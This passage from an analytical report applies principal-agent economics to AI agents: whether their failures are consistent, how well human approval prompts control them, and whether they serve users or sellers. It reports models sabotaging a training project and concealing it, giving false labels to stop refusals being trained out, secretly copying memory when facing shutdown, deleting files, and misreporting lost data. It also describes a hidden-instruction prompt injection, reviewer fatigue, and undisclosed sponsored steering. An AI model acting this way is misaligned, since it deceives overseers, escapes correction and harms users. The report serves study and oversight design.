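The last two causes overlap, since a flawed reward can give a model an aim that nobody intended. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn only that it shouldn't urinate in the living room, and think the bedroom is allowed.

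### Whether the failures point in one direction

Running the same job many times helps to separate the causes. An agent with an aim should go wrong in much the same direction each time, whereas the results of an unreliable agent should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

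Bias is the distance between an agent's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results spread around their average. Suppose the right amount to spend is £400. An agent that always spends £450 has a bias of £50 and no variance, so its mean squared error of 2,500 is entirely consistent. An agent that spends £350 half the time and £450 the other half averages £400, so its mean squared error is also 2,500 but comes entirely from variance. If an agent alternates between £400 and £500, squared bias and variance each contribute 2,500, so half of its error is inconsistent.

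Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. Difficulty does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt, which is little sign of a settled aim to stay switched on.

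Averaging several answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. Averaging works better for answering questions than for taking actions, because an agent often cannot undo an action, such as placing an order, and try again.

The results support the view that much failure on long jobs is due to unreliability, at least in these 2025 models. They are weaker evidence about flawed objectives, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a known right answer and believe that the training objective for those tasks was sound. They worry that when the objective is flawed, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. Consistent error does not prove that an agent has an aim, since an agent could also misread "by Friday" the same way every time.

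### Tests in simulated workplaces

An aim should be easier to detect when it conflicts with the agent's instructions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) set up such conflicts in simulated workplaces. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An AI system played the people in the office, and in most scenarios another model sorted 20 runs for each model tested by outcome.

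In one scenario, the agent works on a research project that will alter another AI model. The agent has objected that the change would stop that model from withdrawing its consent, but the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run, it made the training ineffective, reported a success, and admitted this only when the project lead questioned it directly. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once, and the other ten models never did. These eleven models all interfered openly in some runs, from 2 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

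In another scenario, the user is dishonest. A founder who is closing his company asks the agent to send investors a payout figure that his lawyer has not approved, and then to remove the record of $35,000 he paid himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. An agent that does this is too obedient, the opposite of the problem economists usually worry about. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs, refused in others, and in at least one warned the investors after he had told it to stop. This inconsistency looks more like the scatter Hägele and colleagues measured than a steady aim.

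The best evidence of an aim comes from a simpler experiment in which the researchers could change one sentence and keep everything else the same. Models read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would help a government spy on its citizens. They had to label whether the Claude model had complied, and the correct answer was always no.

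When the models were told that developers would use the "no" labels to train certain refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When they were told that the "yes" labels would be used as the bad examples instead, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. If the models had only been careless, they would have made about as many mistakes in both cases.

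Part of the effect came from a loose instruction. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview gave a wrong label in only 6.7% of calls. In most of the other calls it gave no valid label, usually because it refused to. The researchers also tried the original definition with an official option to decline. The Claude models mostly used it, but several still gave wrong labels, including Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7% of calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, no Claude model gave wrong labels in more than 3.3% of calls.

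These models aimed to preserve refusals they judged to be right, but it is less clear that the aim was their own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and one model reasoned that the refusing model had followed Anthropic's real instructions. An employee who defies her supervisor to uphold what she takes to be company policy is disobedient, but unlike the letting manager, she isn't after a quick fee. Lynch and colleagues also report a case closer to self-interest, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro faced a shutdown and secretly kept a copy of its memory files. They don't report how often this happened.

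*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that AI agents acquire goals such as survival. The 2026 experiments support the narrower claim that some models will secretly work against an instruction when it conflicts with something their training led them to protect.

These results do not show how often this happens in ordinary work. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low rate may only mean they had not found the right scenario for that model. They chose the labelling transcripts around issues that Claude models tend to treat as moral, which may be why GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled only 11.1% and 1.1% of calls. The samples were also small. By the study's statistical method, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

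A model may also behave differently when it identifies a scenario as a possible test, so test results could overstate or understate how often it misbehaves elsewhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the research scenario, and it concealed its interference about as often in those runs as in the rest. In separate work that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and its rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

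### Incidents in real use

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but nobody can rerun them with one detail changed. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib collect several in *How to Count AIs*. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI traced this to how it had weighted certain reward signals, including user ratings, so the cause was a flawed training objective.

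The same year, a Replit coding agent deleted a company's database despite an instruction to change nothing, then wrongly claimed that the data was unrecoverable. The deletion looks like an error or a failure to follow the instruction. The false claim could have been a cover-up or a second error, and the outcome alone cannot show which.

The case that looks most like malice involved MJ Rathbun, an agent that ran on OpenClaw. After a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. Even on that reading, the agent was trying to get its code accepted, which was plausibly part of its assigned task. Similarly, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents that broke into Hugging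 Face were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

These incidents therefore point more to flawed objectives and harmful ways of completing a task than to agents having aims of their own. But the sample is biased, because it would not include an agent that concealed such an aim.

### Whether penalties could work

The dispute about penalties concerns agents that break rules to reach a goal. *AI Agents are not ready* rules out penalties because an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

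Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* that financial sanctions can deter an agent that does not care about money for its own sake, because almost any goal requires resources, above all computing power. For example, an agent that organises poetry readings would hold fewer of them if a court took its budget. A capable agent that knew about a sanction would not commit the offence if the sanction would set its goal back by more than the offence would advance it.

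They also explain why penalties on people would not be enough. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse for the law to punish only Walmart, which may have had no way to foresee or prevent it. The employee knows his own plans and can easily choose not to carry them out. Developers and users are often in Walmart's position, because they cannot predict or watch every decision an agent makes. The comparison is weaker for developers than for users, because a developer can do something close to forming and retraining an agent's character, which Walmart cannot do with an employee.

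A penalty must also fall on the right agent. Arbel and his co-authors imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna takes the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins want the same things and don't care which of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and give Betty her own money before a court can seize it, so the law would have to punish both twins.

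This is harder with AI agents because they can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Shutting down one copy of a model does little to hinder a goal that every running copy shares, but it may seriously hinder a task that only that copy is pursuing for its user.

Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", which could own property, make contracts and be sued. Identifiable people would own it and AI agents would run it. It would act only through a digital certificate, so that a court could trace each action to the corporation and its owners. The agents in charge would need its money and computing power for their goals, which would give them a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals. If they shared control with agents that had different goals, the corporation would lose its assets and fail. The authors expect that each surviving corporation would eventually behave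 like a single agent that a fine could deter.

The argument is coherent, but it depends on how real agents respond to threats. In an online simulation offered to support it, language models adapt to changing legal penalties, which shows that a model can take a stated penalty into account. The labelling experiment supports the same point, since one sentence about consequences changed what the models did.

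That experiment also shows how a threat can backfire. The models gave false labels because an honest label threatened something they were protecting. In another simulation that Lynch and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted files after learning that it could lose access to the system because of its unauthorised changes. Gans and Holden's model predicts this kind of concealment when an agent can destroy the evidence.

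Penalties also need a consistent pattern of behavior to target. If failures on long jobs are mostly inconsistent, as Hägele and colleagues found, a fine would often punish an accident, though the corporation's managers could still respond by adding checks, as human managers do. Another drawback is that the proposal relies on agents wanting to keep their resources, a tendency safety researchers usually treat as a danger. Arbel and his co-authors see it as leverage, but it would work only as long as courts could find and seize the assets.

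### Whether abler agents cost their principals more

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes, but if it has an aim of its own, it can also pursue that aim more effectively. People argued about the overall effect well before companies sold AI agents. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people might gradually lose control. In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure, so measurable targets gradually displace what people want. For instance, an investor who hopes to do good ends up with advisers who are skilled at convincing him that he has done good. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, and these eventually become too powerful to remove.

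The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that research on agency gives no support to the fear that abler agents will leave their principals worse off. He doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch would be worse off with cleverer advisers. He thought it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose an agent produces £100 of value and the principal loses £10 of it to agency problems, keeping £90. If an abler agent produces £200 at the same rate of loss, she keeps £180. She would be worse off with the abler agent only if the loss rose above 55%. Hanson added that economists' models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, yet the losses in them are typically modest.

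Christiano answered that those models assume the principal, like the agent, reasons perfectly. He also thought the child would suffer if a neighbouring monarch got cleverer advisers, because competition would force her to leave more and more decisions to her own advisers. Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…* (2019), objected that Hanson assumed institutions would be able to catch and punish an agent that abused its power.

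For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched the economic research and consulted several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which excludes the accidents that worry many AI researchers. In an example Carlier and Davidson borrow from Stuart Russell, a machine told to reverse ocean acidification succeeds by using up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. Adding such an action to a model would only restate the modeler's assumption that the principal had overlooked it.

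When asked, Christiano said his scenario did not require unusually large agency losses, because AI systems could take an ordinary share from each job and accumulate it until they had more influence over the future than people did. Agency costs include only what an agent takes while he works. If he spends his earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal, that is not an agency cost. Hanson could therefore be right about every individual job without having answered Christiano's worry.

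In the discussion below the review, Hanson argued that those who consider AI a special case have to show why. That is a reasonable starting point, and the 2026 experiments do not yet show that AI is a special case. In the research scenario, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 interfered in 8, 13, 2 and 5 runs respectively, out of 20 each, so interference did not rise steadily from one version to the next. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors overall. But people give more capable agents bigger jobs, so each failure may do more harm even as failures become rarer.

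### Evidence that would settle the question

Lynch and colleagues want researchers to build a fixed, shared set of scenarios that does not favour any developer's models. The rates would be much more informative if researchers chose the set before seeing how any model behaved and ran each scenario a few hundred times instead of 20. They could then change one thing at a time. Errors should vary across repeated runs, and misreadings of the instruction should disappear when it is clearer. A fault in the training objective should disappear when the developer corrects the reward and retrains the model. If the agent has an aim of its own, it should tend towards the same outcome in unrelated jobs, even when the instruction is clear and it is free to decline.

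To estimate how often deployed agents fail, auditors would need to examine a random sample of jobs, using logs that the agents cannot alter. Publicised incidents are not enough to calculate this rate, because nobody knows how many jobs went well or how many failures went unnoticed.

Researchers could test penalties by giving agents a budget of the computing power they need for their task and taking some away when they break a rule. Fewer violations in the logs would support Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's central claim. If the agents reported fewer violations but the logs showed no drop, the agents would have learned to hide their violations.

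## Does approving an agent's actions give people real control?

A user could in theory stop an AI agent's bad decisions, whatever their cause, by requiring the agent to ask before it acts. Most agent software offers this. Before the agent deletes a file or makes a payment, it pauses and shows a prompt describing the action, which the user allows or denies. But this gives the user little control if she doesn't know what she is allowing.

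*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority. The paper's model explains why sensible people often don't overrule their subordinates even when they could.

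### When it pays to accept a proposal unread

A principal and an agent choose among projects that look alike at first. The principal studies them and learns what each is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If she learns, she picks her best project, which is worth B. If only the agent learns, he proposes the project he likes best, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures how well their interests match, and here it lies between 0 and 1. She accepts his proposal because she would do worse choosing blindly. If neither learns anything, they do nothing and she gets nothing. Her payoff is therefore

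EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is what learning costs her in time and effort.

If she studies harder and raises E slightly, she gains B more often, but she gives up the eαB she would have received on average by relying on the agent. The marginal value of learning is the difference:

B − eαB = B(1 − eα)

She should keep studying until a little more learning would cost her that much.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.9 and learning costs 50E². The marginal cost is then 100E, so her best choice is E = 1 − 0.9e. If the agent learns what it needs half the time (e = 0.5), she chooses E = 0.55. If the agent is much more capable (e = 0.95), she chooses E = 0.145, so she understands what she is approving only about one time in seven. Her payoff is then about 87, compared with 78 if she had kept E at 0.55. Light review can therefore be rational when the agent is capable and its goals are close to hers.

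This conclusion assumes that the agent's proposals cannot seriously harm the principal. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that would cost the principal money. An uninformed principal should then approve a proposal only after the agent has given her information that rules that project out.

A software agent can easily break this assumption. Suppose 99 proposals in 100 are worth 90 to the principal, but the hundredth wipes a database and costs her 5,000. The average proposal is then worth about 39, so the true α is 0.39, and with the abler agent she should choose E = 0.63. But there is about a 60% chance that the first fifty proposals include no disaster, and after fifty good results she will probably think α is 0.9 and keep E at 0.145. If two proposals in 100 were disasters, the average proposal would have negative value, and she should refuse anything she hadn't understood.

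In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can gain from being too busy to interfere, because a human subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. They show that the best-run firm in the model always overloads its managers. A deployed AI agent does not reduce its effort because it expects to be overruled, so its user gains nothing from overload except the time she saves by not checking.

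### How often people say yes

The best public figures on approval come from Anthropic's publications about its coding agent, Claude Code. The default settings required approval for every file the agent wrote and every command it ran, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

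Many users had also set their agents to skip some or all approval prompts. About half of command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Among all command-line users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

People let agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let about 20% of sessions run on full automatic approval, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening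 when something goes wrong.

That strategy works only if the user notices in time and the agent stops when told to. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how OpenClaw kept deleting a Meta researcher's email while she sent repeated stop commands from her phone. The deletions ended only when she shut down the process herself.

A reviewer who approves 97% of an agent's requests may be reviewing carefully. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve exactly that share, and the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model would approve nearly everything a capable agent proposed. Only a reviewer's response to a bad request can show whether she has real authority.

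*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the analysis covers only reports of trouble, it can't show how often user approval prevented it.

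### What reviewers miss

To test whether approval gives people real control, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode, in which another model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

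The testers had little reason to be careful, because their own code and databases weren't at risk. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how closely an engineer would guard her employer's systems. But the drop over a session is still striking, because the artificial setting was the same throughout. Fatigue seems to be only part of the problem, since even fresh testers let through more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands.

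*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a shorter test with 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model decided which actions could run and which needed a person's approval. The third group wrote four standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

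The people who reviewed everything blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. In the second group, the model referred all seven to the user, yet people approved 46% of them. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them. But some approvals may have been deliberate. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task but which a traveller might welcome. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, whether or not the user wanted it.

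The group with standing rules did worst. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed everything. Its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, so this result is evidence against the idea that people automatically take more care when they see fewer prompts.

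"Ask" was often a reasonable choice because the categories were broad. A "never" rule on spending, for example, would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested. A "never" rule on private information would have had no downside in this test, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants in all three groups said they felt highly in control, so feeling in control is weak evidence of having control.

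*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among software builders, who became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts the effect of time pressure, since a principal with less time to investigate is more likely to accept a proposal as it stands. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue. Software that learns from past approvals what it may do without asking could therefore mistake a tired user's clicks for her considered preferences.

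### Harm that no single prompt reveals

Reviewers can also read every prompt and still miss the harm, because it arises from a series of steps. Huang argues this using the Replit case, as reported by *Fortune*. The investor Jason Lemkin spent days building a prototype with Replit's coding agent on top of a database of contacts, and wrote his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives, created 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the lost data could not be recovered.

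Huang argues that people give permission for whole tasks, software checks permission for single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A record could list 47 approvals without showing what resulted from them.

The argument is sound, but the Replit case is not the clearest example of it. Deleting 1,206 records is harmful in itself, and a control outside the agent could have blocked the deletion without information about the earlier steps. The case is better evidence that telling an agent not to do something doesn't prevent it, since Lemkin's restrictions were only text that the agent was supposed to follow.

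*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a request that looks harmless but would break the user's instructions. A user tells an agent to send her auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. She can't see the problem unless she knows how the agent made the file.

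In one study, 80 volunteers judged requests to approve an agent's actions. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
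| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and they took more than twice as long to decide. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect helped further. It did better than the full log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each display.

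The statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues produce it from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's account of them. In a separate test without people, their monitor detected 89.2% of violations, so some would never have reached the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to exploit reviewers by wearing them out with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

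### What a click consents to

Under agency law, a principal's consent excuses otherwise disloyal conduct only if the agent has first disclosed the material facts. Suppose the price-comparison firm is the user's legal agent and its software displays the prompt "Buy this washing machine for £430?" If the prompt does not mention the firm's £20 commission, her click probably does not excuse the commission. Clicking "don't ask again" comes close to a general waiver of the duty of loyalty, which the American Law Institute's rules do not recognise.

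For an ordinary purchase, the legal test is instead whether the agent could reasonably believe that she wanted it. Her click is strong evidence that she did, even if she barely read the prompt. The same careless click could therefore bind her to the purchase from the shop and still leave her with a claim against the firm for the hidden commission.

Automatic reviewers can also misjudge how much a user's approval covers. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer let through 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one case, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, it treated approval of an earlier, similar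 action as covering the new one. A human assistant can make the same mistake, but usually knows more about what the employer tolerates.

### Approvals that would give people more control

A better design should let people stop more harmful actions without blocking many more useful ones. Researchers can test this most directly by planting harmful actions, as Anthropic did, and counting how many of them people approve and how many useful actions people block. Developers and researchers have suggested several designs that could be tested this way.

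*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires a little with each request, without testing human reviewers. In the simulation, sending her every action can be less safe than sending her only the riskiest ones, because she has less attention left for each. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions run without approval, asking about risky ones and forbidding some altogether.

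Asking people to approve fewer actions requires a filter to sort them, and no one reviews the actions it wrongly lets through. Yan's results also suggest that people may approve too readily even when they see fewer prompts. A convincing trial would follow two groups for several weeks, one receiving about ten approval requests a day and the other a hundred, and count the harmful actions that ran in each group, including those the filter never referred to a person.

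Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. They may reject plans as a matter of taste or because plans contain more mistakes, but they are clearly using their authority. A plan also lets a user judge the intended result before the agent acts.

Reading a plan takes longer than reading a single prompt, and the plan may become outdated when the agent finds something unexpected. Approving a plan also gives little protection if nothing makes the agent follow it. The Meta researcher had told OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her permission, but its memory system dropped the instruction. Evidence that plan review works would have to include users rejecting plans with planted faults far more often than sound ones, and logs of the agent following the plans they approved.

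Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the agent starts a project without approval and the principal can stop or reverse it later, at a cost. She does so only if the mistake would cost her more than the reversal. Suppose an AI agent buys a washing machine that costs £30 to return. The user would keep the machine if it was £20 worse than the best choice and return it if it was £50 worse. She would lose at most £30 on each purchase, provided she noticed the mistake before the return period ended.

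Backups and checkpoints extend the same protection to files and databases, but they take storage and engineering time, and they can't recall an email or unpublish a secret that others have already copied. The user must also be able to restore her data without relying on what the agent tells her, which in Lemkin's case was wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. A good test would let an agent make known mistakes, then measure how many users noticed them and fully restored their data while they still could.

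A spending limit enforced by a bank protects a user even when she isn't paying attention. But a limit of $500 per order still allows a loss of $5,000 over ten orders, so she also needs a limit on the total. A limit low enough to stop small unwanted purchases will also block purchases she wants. The unrequested purchases in Yan's experiment were $12 of travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, which few sensible limits would have stopped. Researchers could judge a limit by comparing the losses it prevents over many jobs with the value of the good purchases it blocks.

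In a **sampled audit**, someone closely examines a random selection of finished jobs instead of glancing at all of them. Audits that don't meet the earlier condition for deterring an agent can still help the principal by giving her a better estimate of α. She needs a large sample to find rare faults. If one job in a hundred goes badly wrong, she must examine about 300 jobs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did.

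Auditing an agent's actions takes many hours of reviewers' time, and by the time an auditor finds a failure, the damage may be permanent. Planting known faults among the actions would show how many failures the auditor misses. If she finds 45 of 50 planted faults, she has missed a tenth, and the user can raise the estimated failure rate to account for that. If the corrected rate is higher than the user had assumed, the user should reduce what the agent may do without approval.

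## Does the agent serve its user, its developer or a seller?

A prompt that asks a user to approve a purchase shows her what the agent chose, but not any cheaper offer it passed over or who pays the company behind the agent if she accepts. In an example from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law*, a user wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds it at $450 and $425, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller.

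A human agent who did this would have obeyed his instructions, since $450 is under the limit, but breached his duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai illustrate that duty with an agent whose principal will pay $10,000 for 100 widgets. He finds them for $9,000, bills her for $10,000 and keeps the difference.

The dishonest widget buyer wants the $1,000, but a program that buys at $450 gains nothing. Suppose the seller pays the company $30 for the sale. The user loses $25, and she may never learn that a lower price existed. Since the company is the one with a selfish interest in the sale, the useful question is how that interest influences the agent's choices.

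### How a company's interests reach its agent

A company can influence the choice before the model sees any offers. If its search tool lists paying sellers first or leaves out the others, a model that chooses carefully from the list may still buy at $450. The company can also write a preference into the model's standing instructions, steer the user with her personal data, or train the model in a way that favours the company.

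Training may slant an agent somewhat towards its developer, whether or not anyone intended it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how favourably models treat news stories about their maker and about other companies, and finds that some models play down their maker's controversies.

Default settings can also have a large effect. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to write programs that called an AI model, and could choose which company's to use. Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When the researchers supplied invented figures showing that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's in 88% of runs.

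The researchers then ran the same Claude model without the Claude Code software around it. It chose Anthropic's product only 22% of the time, and 16% when told that OpenAI's was better. Free Systems attributes the difference largely to a short description in Claude Code of when to use Anthropic's tools, which the model cited in its reasoning. This is plausible, but the researchers removed all the surrounding software at once, and they would need to remove only the description to measure its effect. When marking code, however, neither agent gave noticeably higher scores to work labelled as its own company's than to work labelled as the rival's.

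### Sponsored flights and books

Google began showing advertisements in the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025. OpenAI began a trial of advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The trial reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). An advertisement can appear next to an answer without changing it, so researchers have tested what happens when a company asks the model to favour a sponsor.

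*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour sponsored airlines. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

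In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in more than 90% of trials when it reasoned before answering. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but models that mentioned the alternative did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it did not disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

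As with the price-comparison firm's commission, the recommendations breach a duty of loyalty only if the assistant's supplier is legally the user's agent. Hiding the sponsorship is harder to defend either way, and Wu and colleagues note that it could count as deception under American consumer law.

The exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern. Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time when GPT-4o graded their replies. When two other models graded the same replies, the figures were 65% and 71%.

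They also varied the commission and the user's wealth in 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. A broker motivated by the commission would presumably respond to its size. The model responded to the site's suggestion and to what the user could afford, which fits divided loyalty without self-interest. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the commission's effect was inconsistent across the models Wu and colleagues tested.

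Users can resist some of this steering by changing their request. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that asking for a neutral table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable one, cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the open models' rate to 2.4%, so most of the effect may come from giving the model a clear criterion. A user who wants a reliable washing machine has no equally simple criterion to give.

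She must also suspect that she needs one. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. These are the results:

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
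| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of the people who faced open persuasion without labels reported noticing any bias. The order of the results had little effect, so most of the influence came from what the chatbot wrote. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. People in every group were also about equally likely to keep their book instead of taking $1. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can change what people choose, but it doesn't show how much they lose when the sponsor's product is worse.

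### An agent that guesses what its user can afford

An agent can also steer its user towards expensive options when no seller is paying. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave personal agents access to information about their users but did not tell the agents to consider wealth. In one run, the user wanted the most affordable flight to Chicago. The agent found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although a $91 ticket was available.

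The study covered about 325,000 runs with 13 models from the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3.5 families. The agents recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans in one part of Colorado, and doctoral programmes in computer science. They chose from lists of 200 options at fixed prices. The 32 invented users were all called Alex and differed in finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods.

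An agent could learn about Alex's wealth in one of three ways, depending on the run: the full profile was in its instructions, it could look up individual details with a tool, or it had to work them out from an email inbox. The users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", so differences in what the agent recommended to them came from the personal information.

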